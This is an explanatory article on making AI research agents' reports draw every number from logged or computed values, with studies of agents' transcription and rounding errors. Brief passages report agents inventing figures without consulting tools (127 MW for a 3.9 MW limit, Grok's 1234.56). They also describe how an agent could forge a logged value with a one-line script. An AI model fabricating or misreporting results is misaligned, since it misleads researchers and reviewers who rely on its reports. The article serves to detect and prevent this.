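# Scientific reports by AI agents in which every number is computed or referenced, not typed

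## What does it mean for a report to refer to its numbers instead of retyping them?

In report-by-reference, the author of a scientific report never types the digits of a result. Instead, the author writes a pointer to a saved value, or a short expression that computes one, and software inserts the digits when it produces the finished document. Statisticians have had tools for this since 2002. The idea matters again because language models now run analyses and write them up, and a model that types a number can mistype it, recall it incorrectly or invent it.

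A model that works this way is a research agent. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a model that acts, for instance by running code or opening files, where a chat assistant would only answer. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes a request, such as a command to run a script, and a program outside the model carries it out. The text that comes back, such as a printed table, an error message or the contents of a file, is the tool output. The model reads it and makes the next call. A research agent analyzes data this way until it has results, then writes a report on them. A current example is Anthropic's *Claude Science*, a desktop application in which the model Claude writes and runs Python, R or shell code, pulls data from scientific databases and saves each result as a numbered version. Its beta was released on 30 June 2026, according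 to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026).

An AI agent usually retypes a value when it moves it from a tool output into a sentence. The model has the output in front of it as text and generates the digits the same way it generates the words, so the number counts as typed. The report-writing module in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) follows the usual order of work. It explores the experiment's folder, composes an article from the code, the outputs and the literature, and then audits the article and repairs the problems it found. The numbers enter the prose during composition, before any audit has started.

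Errors can enter just as easily in later edits. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) outlines a scenario in which an agent, on its third round of revisions, rewrites a results paragraph and gives an accuracy of 84.8% where the data has 81.8%. The sentence still reads well, and a table two pages later still has the correct value.

An agent can type a number that did not come from any tool output. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that uses simulation software to assess how a new connection would affect an electricity grid. It reports that, during testing, some models answered questions about capacity without calling the simulator. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts for a point on the grid whose verified limit was 3.9 megawatts.

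### The four parts

The running example is a made-up result. An agent has tested a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 450 items with known answers. The classifier is right on 367 of them, or 81.6%. A baseline, the simpler method it has to beat, is right on 338, or 75.1%. The gain is 29 items in 450, which is 6.4 percentage points, but anyone who subtracts the two rounded percentages gets 6.5. Both percentages are rounded correctly, but rounding raises the first from 81.5556 and lowers the second from 75.1111, which widens the difference between them. Nguyen and Bagci found slips of this sort, from subtracting rounded values, among the errors that writing agents made without any prompting.

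Report-by-reference needs four things to keep that 6.5 out of the report.

Referring to a number requires an evidence store, the saved record of tool outputs, result files and logs that values may come from. Here that would be a file with the 450 predictions and whatever the evaluation script printed. A folder of files is not enough, because the agent could edit it. Brueckner and colleagues built K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant, around a stricter record. For every tool call, the application adds a line to a log with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model in use and the files that the call read or wrote. Next to each file it stores a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if a single character does. The agent can write files and run commands, but it has no tool that writes to this log, because a record that the model could write would be no evidence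 about the model. This is a good pattern for an evidence store, but it tracks files, not individual numbers. A reader can use it to tell that a results file has changed since somebody cited it, but not which digits in a sentence came from that file.

A reference is a marker that the author writes in place of the digits. It names either a logged value or a piece of saved code.

A program run called the build step then replaces every reference with its value and produces the document people read. Rounding belongs in this step. If the build step rounds each unrounded value once, at the end, the gain comes out as 6.4.

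The last part is a check, an automatic test that a number in the report has the backing the design promises. This check is needed even when software fills in the digits. PaperAnchor, Nguyen and Bagci's add-on for coding agents, has a "generate" mode in which the agent writes a placeholder and the build fills it from a recipe, a few lines of saved Python that compute that one number from the raw results. The printed number then always matches its recipe, but a recipe could consist of the single line "return 6.5", and the report would then contain an invented number with a valid reference. PaperAnchor therefore tests that every recipe opens at least one data file that existed before the writing session and has not changed since, and that the recipe does not contain the printed value as a constant.

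### The sentence typed, drawn and computed

Here is the sentence as an agent might type it:

```
The classifier reached 81.6% accuracy, against 75.1% for the
baseline, a gain of 6.5 points.
```

Report-by-reference comes in two forms. In one, the reference draws a value from a log. Suppose the evaluation script saved these lines:

```
eval.classifier    81.5556
eval.baseline      75.1111
eval.gain           6.4444
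```

The agent then writes the names and leaves the digits to the build step:

```
The classifier reached {eval.classifier}% accuracy, against
{eval.baseline}% for the baseline, a gain of {eval.gain} points.
```

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models write about basketball games this way. The model received the game statistics as named fields and put the field names in its prose, and a small program replaced them with the values.

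An agent can only draw a value from a log if the script saved it there. If the script had saved the two accuracies but not the gain, the agent could not reference the gain, which is the most important number in the sentence. It could run one more line of code to log the gain, or it could do the subtraction itself, which is how it would get 6.5. Some systems, including the one by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, allow a little arithmetic inside a reference. That helps if the log holds unrounded values. If the script saved 81.6 and 75.1, the software will still print 6.5, because the accuracies were rounded before the subtraction.

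The other form computes each value with saved code:

```
rows     = load("predictions.csv")
n        = len(rows)
ours     = sum(r["classifier"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
baseline = sum(r["baseline"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)

The classifier reached {100 * ours / n}% accuracy, against
{100 * baseline / n}% for the baseline, a gain of
{100 * (ours - baseline) / n} points.
```

The build step runs the four lines of code, evaluates the expressions in braces and rounds. With either form the reader sees the same sentence:

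```
The classifier reached 81.6% accuracy, against 75.1% for the
baseline, a gain of 6.4 points.
```

(A reader who checks the subtraction will get 6.5 and may suspect a mistake, so a note about rounding is a kindness.)

A value from the log is only as good as the script that wrote the log, and the report's source doesn't show how the script calculated it. The computed version recalculates the gain from the 450 rows, and anyone can see in the source that the gain is a difference of counts divided by a common total. If the agent finds ten mislabelled items and corrects the file, the computed sentence is right at the next build, but the logged values don't change until someone reruns the evaluation.

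### Why a citation is not enough

An agent could also type the number and cite its source, as in "a gain of 6.5 points (predictions.csv)". This looks like report-by-reference, but the model has only written the number and the file name side by side. Here the file name is correct and the number is wrong. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, notes that language models sometimes cite the right dataset and still present the wrong figure. His example is a model that puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's official figure is 5.7%. A citation tells readers where they could check the number, whereas with a reference, software looks up the value and prints what it finds.

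Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, checked whether typed values matched the source files stored beside them. They audited the electronic notebook of a materials laboratory, where staff attached instrument files to each sample and typed the resulting numbers into a form. Six studies entered by hand contained 26 stored values. The notebook's file-reading software returned the same number for 13 of these and a different number for 4. For the other 9, no attached file yielded the quantity. One entry listed a coating's hardness as 14.1 gigapascals, but the software now reads 8.97 from the file. This may be a typing error, but the file or the software may also have changed, or the person may have picked a different measurement within the file. The form had no field for a source, so the cause can't be determined from the record.

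The language-model agents in the same laboratory were better at recording sources. In the two agent-recorded studies that Penkov and Shen traced, the agents wrote a source file name next to every number they reported. The audit compared a handful of these values with the files, and all of them matched. But the file names were in free text, so a person had to read them to find the files. Penkov and Shen therefore gave every stored value its own fields for the source file and the version of the software that read it. A program can now reread each file and compare the values, and it found no discrepancies in two further studies recorded by agents. Each value is still a stored copy, but the comparison no longer depends on someone deciding to make it.

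A program can also look for the sources of numbers after a model has typed them. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, for example, lists a background reviewer that flags "untraceable numbers" and incorrect citations. Report-by-reference tries to keep untraceable numbers out of the report from the start.

### Tools made for human authors

This approach predates AI agents. *Literate Programming*, a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, describes a system called WEB in which a programmer writes a program and its explanation in one file. One command, "tangle", extracts the code for the machine, and another, "weave", produces a typeset document for people. Both come from the same file, so they agree. Knuth designed WEB for documentation, and it did not handle the results of running the program.

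The statistician Friedrich Leisch applied the idea to data analysis. According to Leisch (2002), in *Sweave, Part I*, people had previously analysed their data first and then written a report around the resulting numbers and graphs. If the data changed, they did both again. Sweave, his tool for the statistical language R, put the analysis code inside the report. Peng (2025), in *Tooling for Reproducible Research*, explains that Sweave differs from Knuth's system in that weaving a Sweave file runs the code and replaces it with the results. Leisch's demonstration has a sentence about the body and heart weights of 144 cats, 47 female and 97 male. In the source file, each of those three numbers is an expression that counts rows in the dataset, so if someone adds a cat, the next run updates the sentence.

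Later tools extended this beyond R and the typesetting language that Sweave required. Peng traces their development through knitr and R Markdown to Quarto, which Kientsch, Neuhauss and Mallona (2026) use for the worked example in *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics*. The motive has stayed the same. In *Rxiv-Maker*, Saraiva, Carlota and colleagues (2025) call it "tedious and error-prone" to update a p-value or a sample size by hand each time they rerun an analysis. Their tool runs code embedded in the manuscript and inserts the resulting values. The July 2026 version of their paper puts the number of submissions to the preprint server arXiv at 3.1 million, which the build calculated from that month's data.

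The notebook is a similar format, and by now probably the more familiar one. *Jupyter Notebooks* (Kluyver, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2016) defines notebooks as documents that combine prose, code and results. The author writes code in small blocks called cells, which run one at a time. Each cell's output appears directly below it and is saved in the file. Mathematicians knew the format from the commercial programs Mathematica and Maple before the open-source Jupyter project spread it to other fields and dozens of programming languages. Agents use notebooks too. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the session's notebook in Claude Science keeps every block of code that Claude runs, with its output and the environment in which it ran.

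A notebook places results next to the prose rather than inside it, so it is not automatically a report-by-reference. In an ordinary Jupyter notebook, an author who wants to state the accuracy in a sentence reads it off the output below the cell and types it into a text cell, which doesn't change if the code later produces a different number. The notebook is still a decent evidence store for anyone who can read code and output, since it keeps them side by side. But it has become less safe to assume that notebook users can read code. *Plainbook* (2026) points out that many people who make notebooks today cannot write code and instead describe what they want to an AI system, which writes it for them.

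All these tools assume that the author wants to use them. Sweave would have let Leisch type "144 cats", but he used an expression because it saved him trouble later. Typing the digits causes a language model no trouble, either at the time or later, so a system for agents has to give the model another reason to write references or ensure that it does. Several such systems now exist. Data-to-paper, described by Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, links the numbers in an agent's paper to the lines of code that produced them.

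In the running example, such a system prevents the erroneous 6.5. It would not catch a sentence that gave the correct 6.4 as the gain on some other test set, and it would not detect the problem if 50 of the 450 items were duplicates. Peng's remark about human work, that a poor analysis can be perfectly reproducible, applies here too. The system also takes more work than typing "6.4", which needs three keystrokes, because somebody has to write and maintain a pointer or a few lines of code for every result in the report.

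## How do numbers go wrong when an agent types them?

Current models rarely mistype a number as short as 81.6, and most of the numbers that agents type into papers are correct. When Nguyen and Bagci audited a random sample of numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, about 4% were wrong. In the examples they give, the agents rounded incorrectly, used the wrong unit or divided by the wrong total, but never mistyped a digit.

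### Copying long lists

Language models make copying errors when they have enough numbers to copy. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code containing every number. In one version of the task, the code only had to assign each number to its own variable. In the other, it also had to add the numbers up. Neither task takes any thought, so almost every error is a copying error.

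To score each run, a program searched the model's output for every number as an exact string of characters. A run was perfect only if the program found them all. A number that the model had rounded or put in scientific notation counted as missing. But the program did not check which variable held which number, so two swapped values would have passed.

With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were perfect. Every gpt-oss-120b run was perfect, and six of the 11 models had no perfect runs. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. The best run with 500 numbers contained 271 of them.

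This result does not measure how often models type wrong digits, because in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the output contained none of the numbers, so the model had failed to do the task at all. The best runs on the longest list all ended at around 260 or 270 numbers, as they would if output length were capped. Haque and colleagues could not rule out a cap because they did not have the raw output lengths. They did establish that models leave numbers out of long lists and that the resulting code can still run without an error message.

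They also point out that small error rates add up. If a model copies each number correctly with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, it copies all *N* correctly with probability *q* to the power *N*. A report with 200 typed numbers, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, has an 82% chance of containing no errors. In their test the decline was steeper, because the share of numbers copied correctly also fell as the lists grew, from 63% to 16% to 7%.

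Newer models do better, but not on every task. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to turn between 200 and 500 data points into a Python list, as an agent does when it prepares a plot. All three models failed on a substantial share of the lists, and failed more often on longer ones. However, the data was deliberately repetitive, and much of it came from simulated oscillations, in which the same values recur.

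In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the same three models and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of up to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on long runs of one repeated letter they often stopped too early or kept going past the end.

Both teams give much the same explanation. When a model copies text, it keeps its place partly by finding the last few characters it wrote in the input and continuing from there. In random text those characters appear in only one spot, but in repetitive text they appear in many, and the model can resume from the wrong one. A column that is mostly zeros is much more repetitive than a table of accuracies.

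When a model makes a copying mistake in the middle of a passage, the result tends to look reasonable. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied exact copying from contracts, scientific articles and code. For one of the models tested, Qwen3-8B, it examined the scores given to each possible next token (the short chunk of text that a model produces at each step). The right token usually scored far above the alternatives when the model copied correctly, but where it made a mistake, the right token had typically scored just below a plausible alternative.

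The copying tests are a good reason not to let a model type out a large table. But a sentence in a results section has two or three short numbers, not 300 long ones, so the tests don't explain why a single number in a sentence would be wrong.

### Computed correctly, answered incorrectly

An experiment with a chemistry simulator comes closer to explaining it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. In most of the numeric questions, the wrong options differed from the right one only in the last digit.

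PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had set up and work out where each answer had gone wrong. They could check, without needing a person or model to judge, whether the agent's own simulation had produced the right value, whether the agent had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it.

They compared two ways of giving the agent the simulator's report. The software running the agent either pasted the whole report into the conversation or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents. Many agent systems save long outputs to files to keep the conversation short.

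The change made almost no difference to what GPT-5.2 computed. Its simulations produced the right value for 65% of the numeric questions with the pasted report and 63% with the file. But among the runs in which the agent had seen the right value, the share that answered with it fell from 95% to 82%.

For example, on one question about acidity, the report correctly gave the pH as 2.751. The agent, GPT-5.1, had also told the simulator to write the pH to a second file, which gave it as 2.75065. The agent read only the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and answered 2.750.

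Some models habitually cut off digits instead of rounding, while others almost never did. In cases where the two methods led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off value 26 times out of 35, GPT-5.1 chose it 19 times out of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it once in 35. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, and GPT-5.2 still chose the cut-off value in 17 of 25 cases. When told to take the value from the simulator's report, both GPT models answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value.

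The multiple-choice format exaggerates the harm, since a pH of 2.750 instead of 2.751 would matter in few papers. But the behavior persisted when Zhang and colleagues removed the options and asked GPT-5.4 for the value. The agent saw no part of the report on 97 of 145 questions and read a file of its own every time.

A build step would have rounded 2.75065 to 2.751, which is encouraging for report-by-reference. But it would not have fixed the runs in which the agent answered with a related quantity from its own file, such as a logarithm, because a reference to that file would have printed the same wrong quantity.

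### Cutting text out instead of typing it

Agents sometimes stop retyping without being told to. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) compares ways of matching classical texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan with their English translations. For each of 452 texts, a model received the original in short segments and the translation as one continuous passage. It had to divide the English among the segments without changing a character.

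When the model did this in a single reply, with no tools, 15 of the 452 outputs failed an automatic check of their structure. One had an inconsistent label, and in the other 14 the English no longer matched the source exactly. Four had an extra quotation mark, two were missing a space between quotation marks, two had curly quotation marks instead of straight ones, and one was missing a hyphen. Another was missing a 12-word phrase from a list of similar clauses. In the last four, the model had changed the accents on Sanskrit names that a scanner had already garbled.

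Those accents are the most worrying of the 15 because the model seems to have improved text it was supposed to copy. Metzger's task did not involve research results, but a model could also try to fix an odd-looking value in a results file.

The same model, working as an agent that could run code, passed the check on all 452 texts. In 445 of the sessions, it wrote code that cut the English out of the supplied passage instead of retyping it. Its instructions told it to run the checking program before submitting, but did not suggest cutting the text with code. The checking program never reported an error, so the agent passed by avoiding copying errors rather than by fixing them.

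These agents had a task in which one wrong character counted as a failure, and they had a program to test for it. An agent typing numbers into a results paragraph normally has no such strict standard and no program to check them.

### Errors in agents' own drafts

The 4% figure comes from agents writing papers under fairly realistic conditions. Nguyen and Bagci took ten research projects whose raw results were public and whose papers appeared after the models' training data ended, then removed the papers and most of the documentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a first draft for each project, and either Sonnet or the smaller Haiku 5.5 revised it over four rounds. In half of the cases, an AI reviewer scored the revisions and the best one was kept, while in the other half the agent revised without a reviewer.

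The 40 finished drafts contained 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed. Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 of these at random, spread across the ten projects, before looking at any automatic checker's results. Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 then each audited all 300 against the raw data, without seeing the writer's account of where a number came from. Notes in the project folders did not count as evidence, because they go out of date.

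Both models called 13 of the numbers wrong and 193 correct, and they disagreed about 9. At least one model classed the remaining 85 as a setting, a convention or not a claim at all. The 4% is 13 out of 300, and it rises to 7% if all 9 disputed numbers are also wrong. Without the 85 that may not be results, the 13 errors are 6% of the total.

A member of the team also recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand, including all 13 that both models had marked wrong and all those on which the models differed. A colleague independently recomputed 50 of the 122. They found 16 errors: ten among the 13, four among the numbers on which the models differed, and two among those that both models had marked correct. The people and the models found similar numbers of errors, but didn't always flag the same ones. Each draft had about 30 new or changed numbers, so a 4% error rate means roughly one wrong number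 per draft.

These are examples from the hand-checked set:

| Kind of slip | Printed | Data gives | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | −3.0% | −3.05% | Rounded toward zero |
| Rounding | +15.1 | 15.04 | Upper end of an interval, rounded up |
| Wrong unit | 48 points | 24 points | 48 episodes out of 200, printed as percentage points |
| Different total | 19.6% | 19.7% | 88 answers out of 446 items, in data that also has a count of 438 |
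| Different runs | +6.8 | 5.9 | A reduction calculated over another set of runs |
| Miscount | 53.6% | 54.0% | Accuracy over one model's readable records |
| Neighbouring quantity | 14 series | 12 series | Two of the 14 were variants of existing series |

Agents also copied values from out-of-date notes that the data contradicted.

Most of these errors are small, and only the wrong unit would badly mislead a reader. Software that fills in the numbers would have rounded the first two correctly. It would still have printed 14 series, because the code the model later wrote for that number also counted 14.

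Nguyen and Bagci found no consistent rise in the error rate per number when a reviewer's score was at stake, although they had expected agents to let their numbers drift from the evidence. The reviewed drafts did contain more numbers, and so more errors in total. In a wider audit of the same drafts, about half of the confirmed errors were already in the first draft, and the agents repeated them while revising. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to make the results look better.

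A number that is one digit off may come from misreading the source rather than from a typing error. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests agents on scanned financial records. More than a quarter of the wrong numbers differed from the right answer in a single digit, but the most common cause of failure was misreading the scan, often taking an 8 for a 6 or a 9. Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. Report-by-reference can't prevent these errors, because the misread value would go into the evidence store and the build step would print it unchanged.

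Some numbers in the same test had no source. In 36 attempts, the model Grok answered before reading any page, often just after a file upload had failed. One of its answers was 1234.56. An agent whose experiment has failed can invent a result in the same way. An agent can also put a real value in the wrong place, which accounted for most of the unsupported numbers in a check of agent-written papers cited by Nguyen and Bagci.

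### Why a later reader is a weak safeguard

One wrong number per draft would matter less if someone caught it before publication. Systems that write papers with agents often already include an AI reviewer, so Nguyen and Bagci tested whether the reviewer's score changes when a draft contains wrong numbers.

They collected 60 recent papers on machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics, and made four altered copies of each. In the first copy they changed one number in the prose so that it contradicted the rest of the paper, and in the second they changed five. These changes were typically two to four points, about the size of a result that researchers might highlight. In the third copy they deleted those five numbers, and in the fourth they removed the experiments section and every table. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus then reviewed the papers, seeing one version at a time, and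 scored each from 0 to 100 against other submissions to the same conference.

| Reviewer | Reviews quoting a planted number (five wrong) | Score drop, one wrong | Score drop, five wrong | Score drop, no evidence | Difference between two reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 91 of 98 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 92 of 100 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 98 of 100 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

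When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. About one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers contained the same values by coincidence. A single wrong number had almost no effect on the score, and five lowered it by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop from five wrong numbers was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

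A review can quote a wrong number without noticing that it is wrong. The count includes numbers quoted in the review's summary, where a reviewer may only be repeating what the paper reported, so "nine in ten" probably overstates how many reviews caught an error. Haiku's scores barely changed when the paper lost all its evidence, so they could hardly be expected to change because of a wrong percentage. Nguyen and Bagci had decided in advance to treat a reviewer's scores as informative only if removing the evidence lowered them by at least 10 points. None of the three reviewers met that threshold, so under that rule the planned comparison between wrong and deleted numbers was inconclusive.

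Either way, an automated writing loop that keeps whichever draft scores highest gets almost no signal that a number is wrong, even if the text of the review mentions it.

Reviewers did much better when they could compare the paper with a correct copy, which a reader of a finished paper doesn't have. In a smaller trial, a model given the original paper and the copy with five wrong numbers side by side preferred the original in 88% to 94% of comparisons.

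The planted errors were also easier to catch than most real ones, because each contradicted something else in the paper. If an agent types 19.6% where the data gives 19.7%, the mistake may not contradict anything else. A reader would then need the raw results to find it, unless the paper also prints the counts behind the percentage, 88 out of 446.

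## How can a report draw a number directly from a logged output?

Before an agent can refer to a logged value, the value needs an address. In the running example, the agent asks for a run of the evaluation script. The surrounding program runs the script, captures what it prints and saves this in the log as, say, entry 17, along with the command. Each value's address consists of the entry number and the name that the script printed:

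```
17.eval.classifier    81.5556
17.eval.baseline      75.1111
17.eval.gain           6.4444
```

In its sentence, the agent then writes {17.eval.gain} for the gain.

The address includes the entry number because agents often run the same script several times. If the agent corrects ten labels and evaluates again, the new results go into a later entry, and the sentence still refers to entry 17 until the agent changes the reference. A reference to "the latest run" would update automatically, but the new number might no longer fit the wording, for example if the sentence calls the gain small.

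As with the log in K-Dense BYOK, the agent must be able to read this log but not write to it. Otherwise it could change 6.4444 to 6.5, and the report would print 6.5 with a valid reference.

Even a locked log doesn't prove that a value came from an analysis, because an agent that can run code can run a one-line script that prints "eval.gain 6.5", and the program will log that output like any other. The log should therefore keep each command next to its output, so that a reader can see where the 6.5 came from.

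### References to fields in a table

The easiest case is a table that is complete before the model starts writing, like the basketball statistics that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave their models. In their method, SymGen, the data is in JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field, and the model puts each field name in double braces. The braces come from Jinja, a language for filling in templates, which models have probably seen often in training. Here is a simplified example with invented scores:

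```
Data:     {"visitor": {"city": "Portland", "points": 104},
           "home":    {"city": "Denver",   "points": 97}}

Written:  {{ visitor.city }} won {{ visitor.points }} to {{ home.points }}.

Printed:  Portland won 104 to 97.
```

If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined", which is much easier to notice than a wrong number.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried two ways of prompting. In the direct version, the model writes the references as it goes. In the indirect version, it writes ordinary text first and then rewrites it with references, which takes roughly twice as many tokens. Of the two models they tested, only GPT-4 could do the indirect version reliably, because GPT-3.5 tended to put references into the first draft.

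To find out whether references made the writing worse, they compared the printed texts with target texts using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score on short biographies of fictional people and things rose from 32 with ordinary text to 37 with the direct version and 38 with the indirect one. On basketball reports, where the data has far more fields, its score fell from 9 to 7 and 8, respectively. At most 4% of the texts in any setting contained a reference that failed to print.

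On 32 questions about company finances, without worked examples, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text but only 21 with direct references. GPT-4, the stronger model, went from 30 to 28. Both models are now several generations old, so the drop is probably smaller with current models.

Three of the researchers checked every reference in 20 basketball reports from each model and judged more than 99.5% of them correct in context. They also tried adding references afterwards with a program that searched the finished text for each value in the data, but this got only 35% right for one model and 46% for the other. A basketball score sheet contains the same small numbers many times, so a 10 in the text could be one player's points or another's rebounds. The model has an advantage because it chooses the field while writing the sentence.

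Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested arithmetic inside references on school mathematics problems in which they had replaced one number with a large one, up to seven digits long. GPT-4 solved 64% of the problems when it did the arithmetic in its own text, 75% when it wrote expressions for the software to evaluate, and 80% when it wrote an ordinary Python program.

References might also help people find mistakes. In one study, 60 participants each judged whether four basketball reports agreed with the score sheet. In two of the reports, hovering over a number showed which field it came from. The researchers made incorrect reports by replacing one reference with another whose value was at most 2 away, so hovering over the incorrect number should have shown a field that didn't fit the sentence.

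Participants reached a decision 20% faster with the references, but they were no better at finding the errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, which may not be an improvement if the answers are no more accurate.

### Passing values by name between tools

A research agent usually has to pass results from one tool to another before it has a finished table. In many systems, the model does this by reading a result as text and typing it into the next request. It can therefore introduce an error before it starts writing the report, and even a correct reference would then print the wrong value.

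The model can avoid this by passing the result by name. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that works this way. Tool results stay in memory as ordinary Python objects, and the model sees each one as a variable name with a short preview. For a list of 100 integers, the preview gives the length, the first five numbers and the last five. If the model writes code to average the list, the code uses all 100 numbers, although the model has read only ten. The model can also pass the whole list to another tool by writing its name, which is much easier than the copying tests that models failed.

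Furgale and colleagues point out that agents already improvise something similar at the command line, saving a large result to a file and running the next command on it. Their framework replaces the file with a typed variable and also checks the type of whatever the agent returns at the end of a task. In their customer-support example, a ticket's priority must be a whole number from 1 to 5. A check like this would reject a word where a percentage belongs, but it would accept 6.4 or 6.5 regardless of which one was logged.

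A variable name is not yet a reliable way for a report to refer to a value. In this framework, variables that the agent creates during a task disappear when the task ends, and later code can change the ones that remain. The framework also keeps a history of tool calls and outputs, which the surrounding program writes and only adds to. A report needs something like that history, or a copy of each value saved when the agent cites it.

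### Building sentences from variables

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, make such copies. Their agent analyzes data in Python and has to state each finding as a "claim", which it creates in code. A command called `bind` makes a claim from a sentence with placeholders and the variables that fill them. In the running example, this might be:

```
bind("The classifier gained {g} points over the baseline.", g=gain)
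```

The software inserts the value and stores the sentence, the variable's name and a snapshot of the value. It also saves every block of code in order, so a reader can rerun the part that produced the variable. A second command, `infer`, derives a new claim from earlier ones and records the agent's reason. When the agent has enough claims, it calls `submit_answer` with the ones that make up its answer.

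The result is a graph that links raw data to variables, variables to bound claims, and bound claims to inferred claims. Jin and colleagues count a conclusion as traceable if every claim in it has a path back to the raw data.

In one of their examples, an agent must decide which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 items and uses 30 a day, so it will run out in 4 days, but a delivery takes 6. The agent binds the 4 days, the 2-day shortfall and a comparison of risk scores, then infers from them that A should come first. Someone who disagrees can check the division, the wording of each claim and the final inference separately.

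The model still types digits in several places. In the warehouse example it typed the original table into its code, so if it had written 210 instead of 120, every later step would have traced correctly to the wrong number. The software rejects a `bind` sentence that has no placeholders, but a sentence with a placeholder could also contain a typed number. The agent's instructions forbid this, but the check Jin and colleagues describe would not catch it.

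An inferred claim can't contain placeholders, so the agent types any numbers in it. In a longer example about card payments, the agent binds a dispute rate of 42.28% for one type of transaction. It then infers that fraud is concentrated in a few channels and correctly retypes 42.28% in the new claim. When the answer is a full report, another language model turns the final claims into prose and retypes all the numbers. Its instructions are to use only those claims and invent nothing.

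`bind` also can't check whether the words around a value are true, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Their payments example includes a claim that card fees average 54.3%. The number came from the data, but the percent sign is probably wrong, because no merchant would pay half of every sale in card fees. The values in that column are probably in a much smaller unit.

Most models have not learned to work like this, so Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to do so. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's sessions, then trained it further on new tasks. Its reward had three parts: the share of its code that ran without errors, another model's judgment of whether each inference followed from its premises, and the quality of the final answer.

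The outcome measure was a "grounding rate", for which one model splits an answer into single factual claims and a judge model decides whether the evidence behind the answer supports each one. The trained agent's rate was 87.6%, compared with 59.5% for the same base model working as an ordinary coding agent and 78.5% for GPT-5.4, the best of the ordinary agents on this measure.

This comparison favors VeriGraph because the judge looked for support among the claims in its graph, which are sentences that the agent created and that its answer was assembled from. For the ordinary agents, the judge looked in the record of the session. An agent can also have a high grounding rate and still answer poorly. A version of VeriGraph that had practised single steps but had never imitated a whole session had a grounding rate of 95%, but it scored 6 out of 100 on questions about tables, while the full version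 scored 74.

The training results are also a reason not to rely on models learning this habit on their own. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the grounding rate fell from 85% after the imitation stage to 76%.

### Checking digits that the model has typed

A system can also let the model type its numbers, make it name a source for each one and then compare the two. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a research system from Google that takes this approach. Before it writes any prose, a model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag with its source. For a number from an experiment, the tag looks like this, with N standing for a line number:

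```
{source: "experimental_log.md:N"}
```

A program checks the outline against the sources, and the model then rewrites or drops the claims that failed. If too few claims have support after two rounds, the system abandons the run. Otherwise it writes the paper section by section, adding new tags, and a "Claim Verifier" compares each number with the line its tag points to. Finally the system corrects or deletes whatever failed and removes all the tags, so readers of the finished paper have no links to follow.

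The comparison is fairly loose. A number passes if it is within 5% of the logged value, so the slip in Nguyen and Bagci's scenario, 84.8% for 81.8%, would pass. The verifier also accepts a match up to three lines above or below the one in the tag. This helps when a model miscounts lines, but logs often list related results together, so a tag can point to the wrong result and still pass. In the running example, the three values are on adjacent lines, so the verifier would accept the classifier's accuracy even if its tag pointed to the baseline's.

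Meng and colleagues call the share of numbers that pass the "claim provenance rate". Across 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numbers and passed 627 of them, or 98.1%. Most of the 12 failures were numbers that weren't results, such as the memory size of a graphics card and a subscript in a formula, which the program had read as −1. Meng and colleagues checked the 12 by hand and found at most two to four real mismatches.

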